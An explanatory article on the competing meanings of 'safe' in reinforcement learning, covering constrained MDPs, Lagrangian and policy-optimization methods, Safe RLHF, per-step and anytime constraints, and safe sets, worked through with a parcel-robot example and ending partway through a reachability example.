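# What "safe" means in reinforcement learning: a taxonomy of safety notions

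## How a reinforcement learner works and why "safe" is ambiguous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that scores the result of an action. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that have scored well, without anyone showing it the right one. Engineers use the method to control robots and communication networks, and AI developers use it to train language models.

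Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with errors that can break something on a real machine. Researchers use "safe" for several properties, and an agent that is safe in one sense may not be safe in another. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bista lists seven notions of safety in common use and calls it "a common mistake" to treat them as one.

### The Markov decision process

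Most of the theory rests on one mathematical object, the Markov decision process (MDP). In the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) give in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, it has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
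- a reward function $r(s, a)$, the score for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

A robot that carries parcels across a building might have a state made up of its position, speed and battery charge. Its actions are motor commands, and it earns reward for a delivery. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything that affects the future. If one of the robot's wheels is cracked and the state does not record it, the model is wrong about what happens next.

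A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each possible action. Following a policy from some starting state produces a run, and the run has a return, the total of its rewards with later ones counting less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 1$, every reward counts in full. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100 instead of infinity, which is one reason theorists like discounting. But at the same $\gamma$, an event 500 steps ahead has a weight of only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007. If designers discount harm the same way as reward, a disaster late in the run counts for almost nothing at the start.

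The world is partly random, so one policy can produce many different returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G],$$

the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, class this objective as risk-neutral, because it ignores how widely the returns spread around their average. A policy that earns 5 every time and a policy that earns 0 or 10 on the toss of a coin have the same expected return.

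### Exploration, resets and damage that stays

An agent that knew $P$ and $r$ could compute its best policy without acting. A reinforcement learner usually starts without knowing them and has to learn by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called exploration. One common method, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action with some small probability ε. García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods do not account for risk, and random actions can damage or injure the agent or anything around it.

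Exploration is tolerable because the agent can start again. Experimenters usually divide its experience into episodes, which are runs with a beginning and an end. After each episode, a reset returns the agent and its surroundings to a starting state. In a simulator, this takes one line of code. *Leave no Trace* (2017) notes that a physical robot needs a hard-coded routine or a person to put it back by hand. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts the usual benchmarks, where a reset is always available, with the real world, where experience is continuous and not divided into episodes.

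Learners depend heavily on this help. In the experiments of *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robotic manipulation, restoring the scene less often made agents learn less efficiently from their interactions. Returning only the robot's arm to its usual pose, which doesn't require a person, raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points at a scene-reset interval of 320 and by 10 points at an interval of 2,560. The arm's pose was only part of the problem, because a scene can also reach a state from which the robot cannot recover, after which the scene provides no useful learning signal.

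Without resets, no learning method can guarantee a good result unless it relies on some further assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it has seen tells it which is which. If it ignores either action, it may miss the high reward, but if it tries one, it may be stuck with the low reward. They argue that nearly all of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. Periodic resets are one way to make that assumption true.

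An absorbing state is one that no action leads out of. Such a state is not necessarily bad. Theorists often model the ordinary end of an episode as an absorbing state with zero reward, so the far side of the building and the bottom of a stairwell can look alike in the transition function. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives two examples of changes that an agent cannot undo. An agent with only glue cannot restore a glass it has dropped, and it cannot take the cream back out of a cup of coffee, though nobody wants it to do the latter.

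Irreversible harm is damage that no sequence of actions can undo, so whether harm is irreversible depends on whose actions count. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) defines a state as reversible if it lies in the same connected part of the MDP as the starting states, and gives the agent an extra action that calls a supervisor to reset everything. By that definition, a robot wedged behind a door may be in an irreversible state even though a person could free it in a minute. The harm is fully irreversible only if the person cannot undo it either.

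"Safe" can also refer to the agent's behavior during learning or in deployment. During learning, the agent explores and its policy keeps changing, while in deployment it runs the final, trained policy, usually with little or no exploration. Engineers who train a robot in a simulator can let it fall ten thousand times and care only about the trained policy. If they train on hardware, the falls during learning matter too. Simulator training does not permanently settle whether the agent is safe, because, as Plaut and colleagues argue, a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations in deployment that its training never contained.

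### Why cost is separate from reward

Bista warns against relying on penalties in the reward to make an agent careful. If a collision carries a penalty of −100, the agent may still choose to collide if it expects a higher total reward from doing so, or if the designer has set the penalty on the wrong scale. Safe reinforcement learning therefore often records unsafe or unwanted events at each step in a separate cost, $c(s, a)$. Designers can then look for the policy with the highest reward among those with acceptable costs.

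Constraints often cap cost with either a budget or a limit. A budget is the maximum total cost allowed over a run. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car, which has to reach a charging station on the energy in its battery. It does not much matter which stretch of road uses the most. A limit is the maximum cost allowed at a single step. The torque on a robot's joint needs a limit because gentle movements at other steps do not make up for exceeding the maximum. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware.

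One machine can need several kinds of constraint at once. For a drone that relays network traffic, Bista rules out collisions at every moment, constrains delay statistically over a window of time, and sets a battery reserve requirement for the whole mission.

### Two uses of "and/or"

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". They say this can apply "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Each "and/or" can mean the first option, the second, or both, so the definition allows nine different demands.

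Two teams can have different goals and both be doing safe reinforcement learning by the 2015 definition. One team wants only reasonable performance in deployment. Its robot can crash any number of times during training, but once deployed, its reward must not collapse on a bad day. The other team wants its robot to respect constraints during learning. The team may tie the robot to a rail during training and set no requirements for what the robot does once untied.

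Later authors have resolved the "and/or" in different ways. Kushwaha and colleagues drop the clause about performance and require an agent to satisfy its constraints "during training and deployment", which is much stricter. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which is about updating policies that are already safe, defines a safe policy only by its deployed behaviour, regardless of how many accidents happened during training. When the agent always takes the action it rates highest, that action must be safe in every state where an unsafe action exists.

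Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call the term "heavily overloaded" and identify four uses of it: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and acceptance of human intervention. They read the 2015 definition as covering only the first two. Their own version keeps its wording, including "and/or", and adds the other two. Respecting constraints does not ensure either addition, because an agent can stay within every limit its designers wrote down while those limits measure the wrong thing, and a limit does not give anyone a way to stop the agent.

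### Three routes across a building

Even in a small example, what counts as safe can depend on which notion of safety is used. The parcel robot makes one crossing per episode and can take any of three routes. There is no discounting, so the return is the reward for that crossing.

| Route | What happens | Probability | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crosses without incident | 1 | 6 | 0 |
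| B | Crosses with two minor bumps, at separate steps | 1 | 8 | 1 for each bump |
| C | Crosses without incident | 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| C | Falls down a stairwell, which destroys the robot | 0.01 | 0 | 100 |

Routes A and B have expected returns of 6 and 8. Route C has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9. An agent that only maximises expected return therefore takes route C on every crossing. More training would not change this, since an agent that knew the odds exactly would make the same choice. Even with a penalty of 100 for a fall, route C's expected return would be 8.9, still higher than B's.

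The figure of 9.9 also depends on having a working robot at the start of each crossing. A simulator supplies one when it resets, but in the building somebody has to buy any replacement.

Other notions of safety lead to different choices among the three routes, and they differ on the bumps as well as the stairwell. Five questions distinguish these notions.

- *What is limited?* It may be the total cost of a run, the cost at any one step, the chance that a violation happens at all, or how bad the return can get.
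- *Over what period?* A single step, one crossing, the whole of learning and the robot's working life are all possible answers. A risk of 1 in 100 per crossing looks small for one crossing and very large for a thousand.
- *Averaged over what?* Most methods constrain the expected cost of an episode, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) observe in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, and a policy can pass that test and still be unsafe in its worst episodes. They look instead at the average cost of the worst 10 per cent. Some notions do not average over runs at all.
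- *With what certainty?* A constraint may have to hold with a stated probability such as 0.99, or almost surely, meaning with probability one. It may also have to hold under every model of the world in some set, in case the designer's favourite model is wrong.
- *From when?* A guarantee about the trained policy leaves out every fall on the way to it. A guarantee from the first step of learning has to hold while the agent still knows nothing about the stairwell, unless someone has told it.

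## Limits on expected total cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits the total cost of a run, averaged over every run the policy could produce. Its mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. A CMDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions added and a budget for each. With a single cost $c$ and a budget $d$, a policy has the expected total cost

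$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Researchers call a policy feasible if it meets the budget.

For the parcel robot, route A has a cost of 0 and route B has a cost of 2, one for each bump. Route C has a 1% chance of a fall that destroys the robot, and a fall has a cost of 100, so its expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1. A budget of 1 therefore allows route C but not route B. Route C also has a higher expected return than route B. Its lower expected cost depends on the designer's decision to count one fall as 100 bumps.

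### The linear program

If designers know the transition function and there are not too many states, they can solve a CMDP exactly with a linear program. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within fixed bounds, and standard software does this efficiently. Here the variables describe how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there:

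$$x(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The expected return is then $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the expected cost is $\sum x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Both are plain weighted sums, so the budget becomes one linear constraint. The frequencies must also be ones that some policy could produce. They cannot be negative, and for every state they have to satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a'),$$

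where $\rho(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$. In words, the agent is in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. Once the program has found the best frequencies, the policy follows by division: in state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

The robot makes one decision per crossing, so its linear program has only three variables, the shares of crossings on each route, which add up to 1. The program maximises $6x_A + 8x_B + 9.9x_C$ subject to $2x_B + x_C \le d$. With a budget of $d = 0.5$, the solution is $x_A = x_C = 0.5$. The robot tosses a fair coin to choose between routes A and C, for an expected return of 7.95 and an expected cost of 0.5. Without randomising, it would have to take route A every time, for a return of 6.

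An ordinary MDP never requires randomising, because some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state. A budget can make randomising necessary, as with the robot, whose fixed routes have costs of 0, 1 or 2, so that only a mixture can use up a budget of 0.5. One constraint is therefore enough, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomising with having several. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) reports a result by Feinberg and Shwartz for problems with a fixed starting state and the same discount factor for reward and cost. With one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and there only between two actions. This follows from the linear program, which has a solution at a corner of the region of allowed frequencies. A corner has at most as many non-zero variables as the program has constraints. Each visited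 state needs one action, so a single budget allows only one extra action.

### Putting a price on cost

Many problems have too many states for a linear program, or a transition function that nobody knows. The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which turns the budget into a price. It introduces a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier, and replaces the constrained problem with

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d).$$

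For a fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the reward $r - \lambda c$.
2. Measure the policy's expected cost and change the multiplier to $\lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, or to zero if that is negative, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget. Bista describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation".

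With a multiplier of $\lambda$, routes A, B and C are worth 6, 8 − 2λ and 9.9 − λ to the robot. Route C is best when λ is below 3.9, and route A is best when it is above. At 3.9 the two routes tie, and choosing between them with a fair coin meets the budget of 0.5. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best expected return rises with the budget, so raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 0.39 to the return.

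Both methods give the same return here, 7.95. This is an example of a general result. Every linear program has a dual program, whose variables include the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998), proved that the linear program for a CMDP and its dual have the same optimal value under suitable conditions.

A fixed penalty in the reward is equivalent to a multiplier that never changes. No fixed penalty makes the coin toss uniquely best, because the robot prefers route C below 3.9, prefers route A above it, and is indifferent between them at 3.9. An adjustable multiplier can keep the robot switching between the two routes. Suppose that $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the robot always takes the best route for the current $\lambda$. Route C exceeds the budget by 0.5, so each update adds 0.25 until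 $\lambda$ reaches 4.0. The robot then switches to route A, $\lambda$ drops to 3.75, the robot switches back to route C, and the cycle repeats. Over many updates the robot takes each route half the time, as it should. But the expected cost of its current policy is always either twice the budget or zero, so the trained policy depends on when training stops.

Neural networks usually change their policies more gradually, but Bista warns that the method can still oscillate and that the policy violates its constraint if the multiplier reacts too slowly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the instability as widely recognised even with a single multiplier. Several remedies come from control engineering. The plain update responds to the excess cost accumulated so far, while PID Lagrangian methods also respond to the current excess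 and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop, estimates whatever is disturbing the cost, and compensates for it. The plain and PID updates are special cases of this method, which reduced oscillation in simulated tasks.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

In 2017, Lagrangian methods could converge to a policy within budget, but they gave no guarantee about the policies used during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented the first general method for neural network policies with a bound on the cost of the policy after every update. Each update picks the policy with the highest estimated gain in return among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. The average divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities must also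 be at most $\delta$. The policies have to stay close because the estimates come from states that the old policy visited, and a very different policy would visit others.

The bound on the new policy's expected cost is

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change, over all states, in expected cost when the agent follows the new policy for one step and the old policy afterwards. The bound is the budget plus some slack, which can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the slack is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows an expected cost 14 units above the budget. The bound also applies only to the average over runs, so a single run can exceed it.

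Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep every policy within budget if the starting policy was, but its steps are too small to be practical. Even the looser bound applies only to an exact solution of the update, and the algorithm computes an approximate one. In tests on simulated walking robots, the algorithm raised reward while enforcing the constraints.

PPO-Lagrangian, a later and simpler method, satisfies constraints better than Constrained Policy Optimization (2017), according to *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023). PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The paper also describes Constrained Policy Optimization and its descendants as needing a great deal of computation.

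### Why this notion dominates

Expected total cost is popular largely because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it has the same mathematical structure as expected return. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the expected total of $r - \lambda c$ is $J(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$, so any algorithm that maximises return can also handle a cost weighted by $\lambda$. Bista notes that PPO needs only small code changes.

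Roughly half of the algorithms in the table compiled by Wachi and colleagues use this formulation. The shared software libraries mostly cover it and a stricter version, in which the total cost must stay within budget with probability one. Despite the formulation's popularity, the same table lists no theoretical guarantee of safety for either Constrained Policy Optimization or PPO-Lagrangian.

When reward and cost share a discount factor, late harm counts for little. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that is certain to make the robot fall at step 500 would satisfy a budget of 1. Designers can avoid this by discounting cost less than reward, or not at all, but then they can no longer combine the two in a simple sum.

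Choosing the budget is also hard. Ganai and colleagues observe that it often takes a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. Designers usually set the budget above zero, which allows some cost on average. This makes it unsuitable for preventing collisions, where the constraint has to hold at every step.

Developers of language models have adopted the same formulation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards responses that people prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated preferences about helpfulness from those about harmfulness. One learned model scores helpfulness as reward, and another scores harmfulness as cost, with harmful responses above zero. They initially wanted no response to any prompt to have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they instead limited the average cost over prompts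 and responses, using a multiplier to balance reward against cost. Human evaluators found the small model Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training. But an average limit allows harmless responses to offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses that score −1 and one that scores +5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also handle images. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds a requirement of high confidence that it does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text, without changing the trained model.

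### What the average hides

A CMDP treats two policies with the same expected cost as equally safe. A robot that bumps into something once on every crossing has an expected cost of 1. So does a robot on route C, which has no cost on 99 crossings out of 100 and a cost of 100 on the remaining one. On that crossing the robot exceeds the budget a hundredfold, but its policy is still feasible. Similarly, a robot that chooses its route by coin toss runs the full 1 per cent risk of a fall on half of its crossings, and the crossings on route A bring the average down to 0.5 per cent.

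A limit on expected cost can also let easy situations offset violations in hard ones. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag et al., 2026) gives an example with two equally likely contexts, A and B, in which planners tolerate violations in at most 5 per cent of decisions. A risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 but violates a constraint 60 per cent of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and violates a constraint 10 per cent of the time in context B and never in context A. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and is always safe. If the 5 per cent limit applies to the average across contexts, the cautious plan is best in both, and all the violations happen in B, at twice the tolerated rate. If the limit applies to each context separately, the planner has to defer in B, and the average reward falls from 0.80 to 0.55.

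The researchers found the same pattern when they trained several learners to plan missions in a wargame simulator. In one of the five scenarios, a learner with a constraint on its average cost met its budget but violated limits almost four times as often as allowed. Their own method allows only plans that pass a check by a calibrated risk model. Its estimated violation rate was at most 5 per cent in every scenario, and it earned about as much reward as the best of the other constrained learners.

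Verifying a limit for each context takes more evidence than verifying a limit on the average. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5 per cent of the time, a learner needs at least 59 trials of that plan without a violation, which it cannot collect if it avoids the plan. It may defer every time and have a perfect safety record, but that record does not show whether the learner failed to find an acceptable plan or none existed.

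The CMDP constraint also limits expected cost only as calculated at the start of a run. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that has an expected-cost budget of 5 and can enter a tunnel that may be rocky. On the way, it receives a terrain reading, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The expected cost of going on is 2 after a good reading and 8 after a bad one. Going on regardless of the reading therefore has an expected cost of 5 at the start, which is within budget, and it earns more reward than any other feasible policy. Under this policy, the rover gets a bad reading and drives on in half of all runs, although another tunnel would have kept it within budget.

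Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". It comes from the definition of the problem, so a better algorithm for solving CMDPs would not remove it. Banning randomised policies would not remove it either, because the rover's policy is already deterministic. If the rover replanned after the bad reading with the same budget of 5, it would choose the other tunnel, so the policy that was best at the start is no longer the best.

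### Bounding cost after every history

A direct repair is to apply the constraint again at each point of the run. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do this for every history, meaning the sequence of states and actions so far. For each history $h$ that the policy could produce, the expected cost of the rest of the run has to satisfy

$$V_c^\pi(h) \le \theta(s_t),$$

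where $s_t$ is the present state and $\theta$ is a threshold that designers can set separately for each state. Discounting starts afresh at $s_t$, so distant costs regain their weight as they come closer.

An ordinary finite CMDP that has a solution always has an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. Gan and Mandal show that this is no longer true under their constraint. In their example, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where one action has reward 1 and cost 1 and the other has no reward or cost. The threshold is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two states. A stationary policy must behave the same way in state 3 wherever the run began. Any chance of the costly action would exceed the threshold in state 1, so a stationary policy that meets the constraint earns nothing. A policy that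 remembers the starting state can reserve the costly action for runs that start in state 2. It earns $\gamma/2$ on average, because half the runs start there and the reward comes one step later.

Designers might accept the loss and look for the best stationary policy anyway. Gan and Mandal prove that this is NP-hard, even if an approximate answer will do and the policy may break each threshold by a small amount. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem could be used to solve a vast range of other problems efficiently, and nobody knows whether such a method exists. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every statement in a list is true. Each variable becomes a state with two actions. Runs that arrive from a statement containing the variable need one action there, and runs that arrive from a statement containing its negation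 need the other. A stationary policy can use only one setting for each variable, so finding a good policy amounts to solving the puzzle.

A policy with memory can act differently in the same state depending on the history. Writing such a policy down in full could take exponential space, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Gan and Mandal avoid this by computing the policy's action probabilities only for the current history. For each state, their algorithm finds the set of pairs of expected return and expected cost that feasible policies can achieve from there. It starts with sets that are too large and repeatedly removes pairs that no combination of actions and next-state pairs could produce. The algorithm works on a grid, so this process must end. During the run, the agent keeps track of one target pair. At each step, the algorithm converts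 the target into action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state.

The computation takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. The resulting policy's return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and each expected cost exceeds its threshold by at most $\delta$. The algorithm requires the transition function as input, so it is a planning method and not yet a learning one. The grid grows exponentially with the number of costs, and the demonstration has only four states and five actions.

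Ho and colleagues had proposed a related fix three years earlier, for agents that cannot observe their state directly and must work with probabilities. At every history, they add the cost already incurred to the expected cost still to come, and require the sum to stay within the original budget. A robot that has had an unlucky bump therefore has less of its budget left, whereas Gan and Mandal's constraint would give it a fresh one. Ho and colleagues also prove that if any policy satisfies their constraint, there is an optimal policy that does not randomise.

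One paper compared its algorithm with a near-optimal planner for the ordinary expected-cost constraint. In this comparison, a violation is a run in which the accumulated cost exceeded the budget at some point.

| Problem | Violations, ordinary constraint | Reward | Violations, recursive constraint | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tunnel example | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75% | −1.69 | 0% | −5.75 |
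| RockSample (4,4) | 51% | 10.43 | 0% | 6.52 |
| RockSample (5,7) | 41% | 11.98 | 0% | 11.77 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 36% | 10.78 | 0% | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 0% | 1.03 |

The stricter constraint barely reduced the reward in one problem but reduced it by more than a third in others. The algorithm handles only one kind of cost. On some problems it may never finish, because it might have to search infinitely far ahead to confirm that a policy stays within the constraint.

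If the budget of 0.5 applies throughout the crossing, either repair rules out the parcel robot's coin toss, because the robot's expected remaining cost is 1 once the coin has sent it down route C. Only route A remains, and the expected return drops from 7.95 to 6.

With a budget of 1, the result depends on whether the robot can see the danger in advance. Suppose that the floor by the stairwell is wet on one crossing in a hundred, and that the robot is certain to fall if it walks on when the floor is wet. At the wet floor, the expected remaining cost of walking on is 100, so the robot has to turn back. If it cannot turn back, it is not allowed to take route C. Now suppose instead that the robot slips without warning, and that the designer assigns the risky step its average cost of 1. The expected remaining cost then never exceeds 1, so route C satisfies both constraints even though the robot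 still falls once in a hundred crossings.

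## Limits that must hold at every step

A limit on expected total cost lets harmless steps offset harmful ones, but some requirements must hold at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A self-driving car has to avoid collisions at every moment. A robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, because a single early release permanently ruins the task.

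They call this kind of problem a state-wise constrained Markov decision process. It has the same parts as a CMDP, except that a limit $w$ on the cost of each step replaces the budget $d$ on the expected total. The two problems allow different sets of policies:

$$\Pi_{\text{CMDP}} = \{\pi : J_c(\pi) \le d\},$$

$$\Pi_{\text{state-wise}} = \{\pi : c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \text{ at every step of every run}\}.$$

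The cost here depends on the next state as well as the current state and action. This matters for the parcel robot because the step beside the stairwell has an average cost of 1, but its actual cost is either 0 or 100.

A limit of 1 per step therefore rules out route C. It allows route B, because the two bumps happen at separate steps and each has a cost of 1. A CMDP with a budget of 1 allows route C and rules out route B, so neither constraint is a stricter version of the other. A limit of 0 leaves only route A. Tossing a coin between routes A and C doesn't satisfy either limit, because some of those crossings still end in a fall.

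### Three readings of "at every step"

Papers on this subject differ in which quantity they limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) limits the expected cost of each step, and calls this constraint "hard" because costs at different steps cannot cancel. In its example, the cost is −1 in odd-numbered episodes and +1 in even-numbered ones, and any cost above zero is a violation. The total over 100 episodes is zero, but the agent has violated the constraint in 50 of them. However, expected cost still averages over the random outcomes within a single step, so a limit of 1 allows route C.

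Zhao and colleagues require the actual cost of each step to stay within $w$ almost surely. Gan and Mandal point out that such a constraint often amounts to a set of permitted actions for each state and time.

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the running total. Their anytime constraint is

$$\Pr\left[\sum_{k=1}^{t} c_k \le d \ \text{ for every } t\right] = 1.$$

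One example is a car driving between two cities. The cost is the fuel it burns, the budget is the capacity of its tank, and a filling station has a negative cost. A car that runs out of fuel ten kilometres before the station cannot use the fuel it would have bought there.

With the same number, 1, the CMDP and these three constraints allow four different sets of routes:

| What has to stay at or below 1 | Routes allowed | Best expected return |
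|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost (CMDP) | A, C | 9.9 |
| Expected cost of each step | A, B, C | 9.9 |
| Actual cost of each step | A, B | 8 |
| Running total at every moment | A | 6 |

An anytime constraint forces the agent to track the cost it has already incurred. Suppose the budget is 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second step offers a reward at a cost of 1. An agent that ignores its past costs must always refuse the reward, while one that tracks them can accept it in half of all runs. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

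Adding the running total of costs to the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with a single state and no randomness, because the task includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. With two budgets, it is NP-hard to find any policy that satisfies both. Rounding the costs makes the problem manageable if designers accept going slightly over budget. In the experiments, the exact method took about a minute on runs of 15 steps, while a version that could exceed the budget by up to 10 per cent handled 100 steps in about two seconds.

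The best return can also jump when the budget changes slightly. With an anytime budget of 2, the robot can take route B, but with 1.99 it has to take route A, and its return drops from 8 to 6. In a CMDP, the robot would adjust its mixture of routes and the return would change gradually.

### Which requirements are which

Collisions, joint torque and traffic rules need a limit at every step, because a single violation is enough to cause harm. Wear, fuel use and radiation exposure accumulate, so designers usually care about the total. Fuel needs the anytime version of a limit on the total, since a vehicle stops as soon as its tank is empty. For wear, the operator of a large fleet may care only about the average repair bill, so a CMDP is a reasonable model.

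One task can contain both kinds of constraint. Ganai and colleagues simulated two drones that had to pass through a narrow tunnel. The drones had two strict requirements at every step, which were to avoid the walls and to stay more than 0.5 metres apart. They also had a soft constraint, with a budget, to stay within 0.8 metres of each other for communication. Only one drone fitted through at a time, so they had to separate for part of the run. The researchers ranked avoiding the walls above keeping the drones 0.5 metres apart, and to keep them off the walls, their method briefly let the drones come too close together.

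### Safe now, but not for long

An agent can respect a limit now and still have no way of respecting it later. Suppose a car must not hit a wall, and it is five metres away, heading towards the wall at 100 km/h. It has not yet broken the limit. But if its brakes can slow it by at most 10 m/s², it needs 38.6 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 93 km/h even with full braking.

A car with speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At a distance $x$ from the wall, it can therefore avoid a crash only if

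$$v^2 \le 2ax.$$

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses this region for the starting states of a simulated braking task. With the same brakes, the highest safe speed at five metres is 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) identify two ways an agent gets into such a position. One is a constraint that covers too few future steps. They simulated a braking controller that planned five steps ahead, and by the time it braked as hard as it could, a crash was unavoidable. The other is a poor policy. After 50 steps of training, their learner drove into the obstacle, but after 10,000 it stopped in time.

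Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every state has at least one safe action. That assumption fails for the speeding car, which will soon be in a state where every action leads to a crash.

### The safe set

Let $h(s)$ measure how far state $s$ is over the limit, so that $h(s) \le 0$ means the limit holds. The safe set contains every state from which some policy can respect the limit for ever:

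$$S^* = \{s : \text{some policy from } s \text{ keeps } h(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

Terminology varies across the literature. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses "safe set" for all states that currently break no limit, and "feasible set" for the states from which a particular policy never breaks one. Many papers call $S^*$ the largest feasible set.

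If a policy can respect the limit forever from one state, it can also do so from the next state it reaches. Every state in $S^*$ therefore has at least one action that keeps the agent in $S^*$. The agent only needs to check at each step that its action leads to another state in $S^*$, rather than check an infinite list of future conditions.

Backward reachability finds the set by starting from the violations. If the result of each action is certain and there are finitely many states, the procedure is:

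1. Mark every state that breaks the limit.
2. Mark every other state from which all actions lead to marked states.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The marked states form the backward reachable set, which *CrossSafe* (2026) describes as the states from which failure is inevitable under any policy. The unmarked states are the safe set.

For a small case, put a car on a line of cells leading to a wall. In each step it moves forward by as many cells as its speed, and then changes its speed by at most 1. Its top speed is 3. It may stop at distance 0, touching the wall, but a negative distance is a crash. After marking the crashes, the procedure needs three rounds of step 2:

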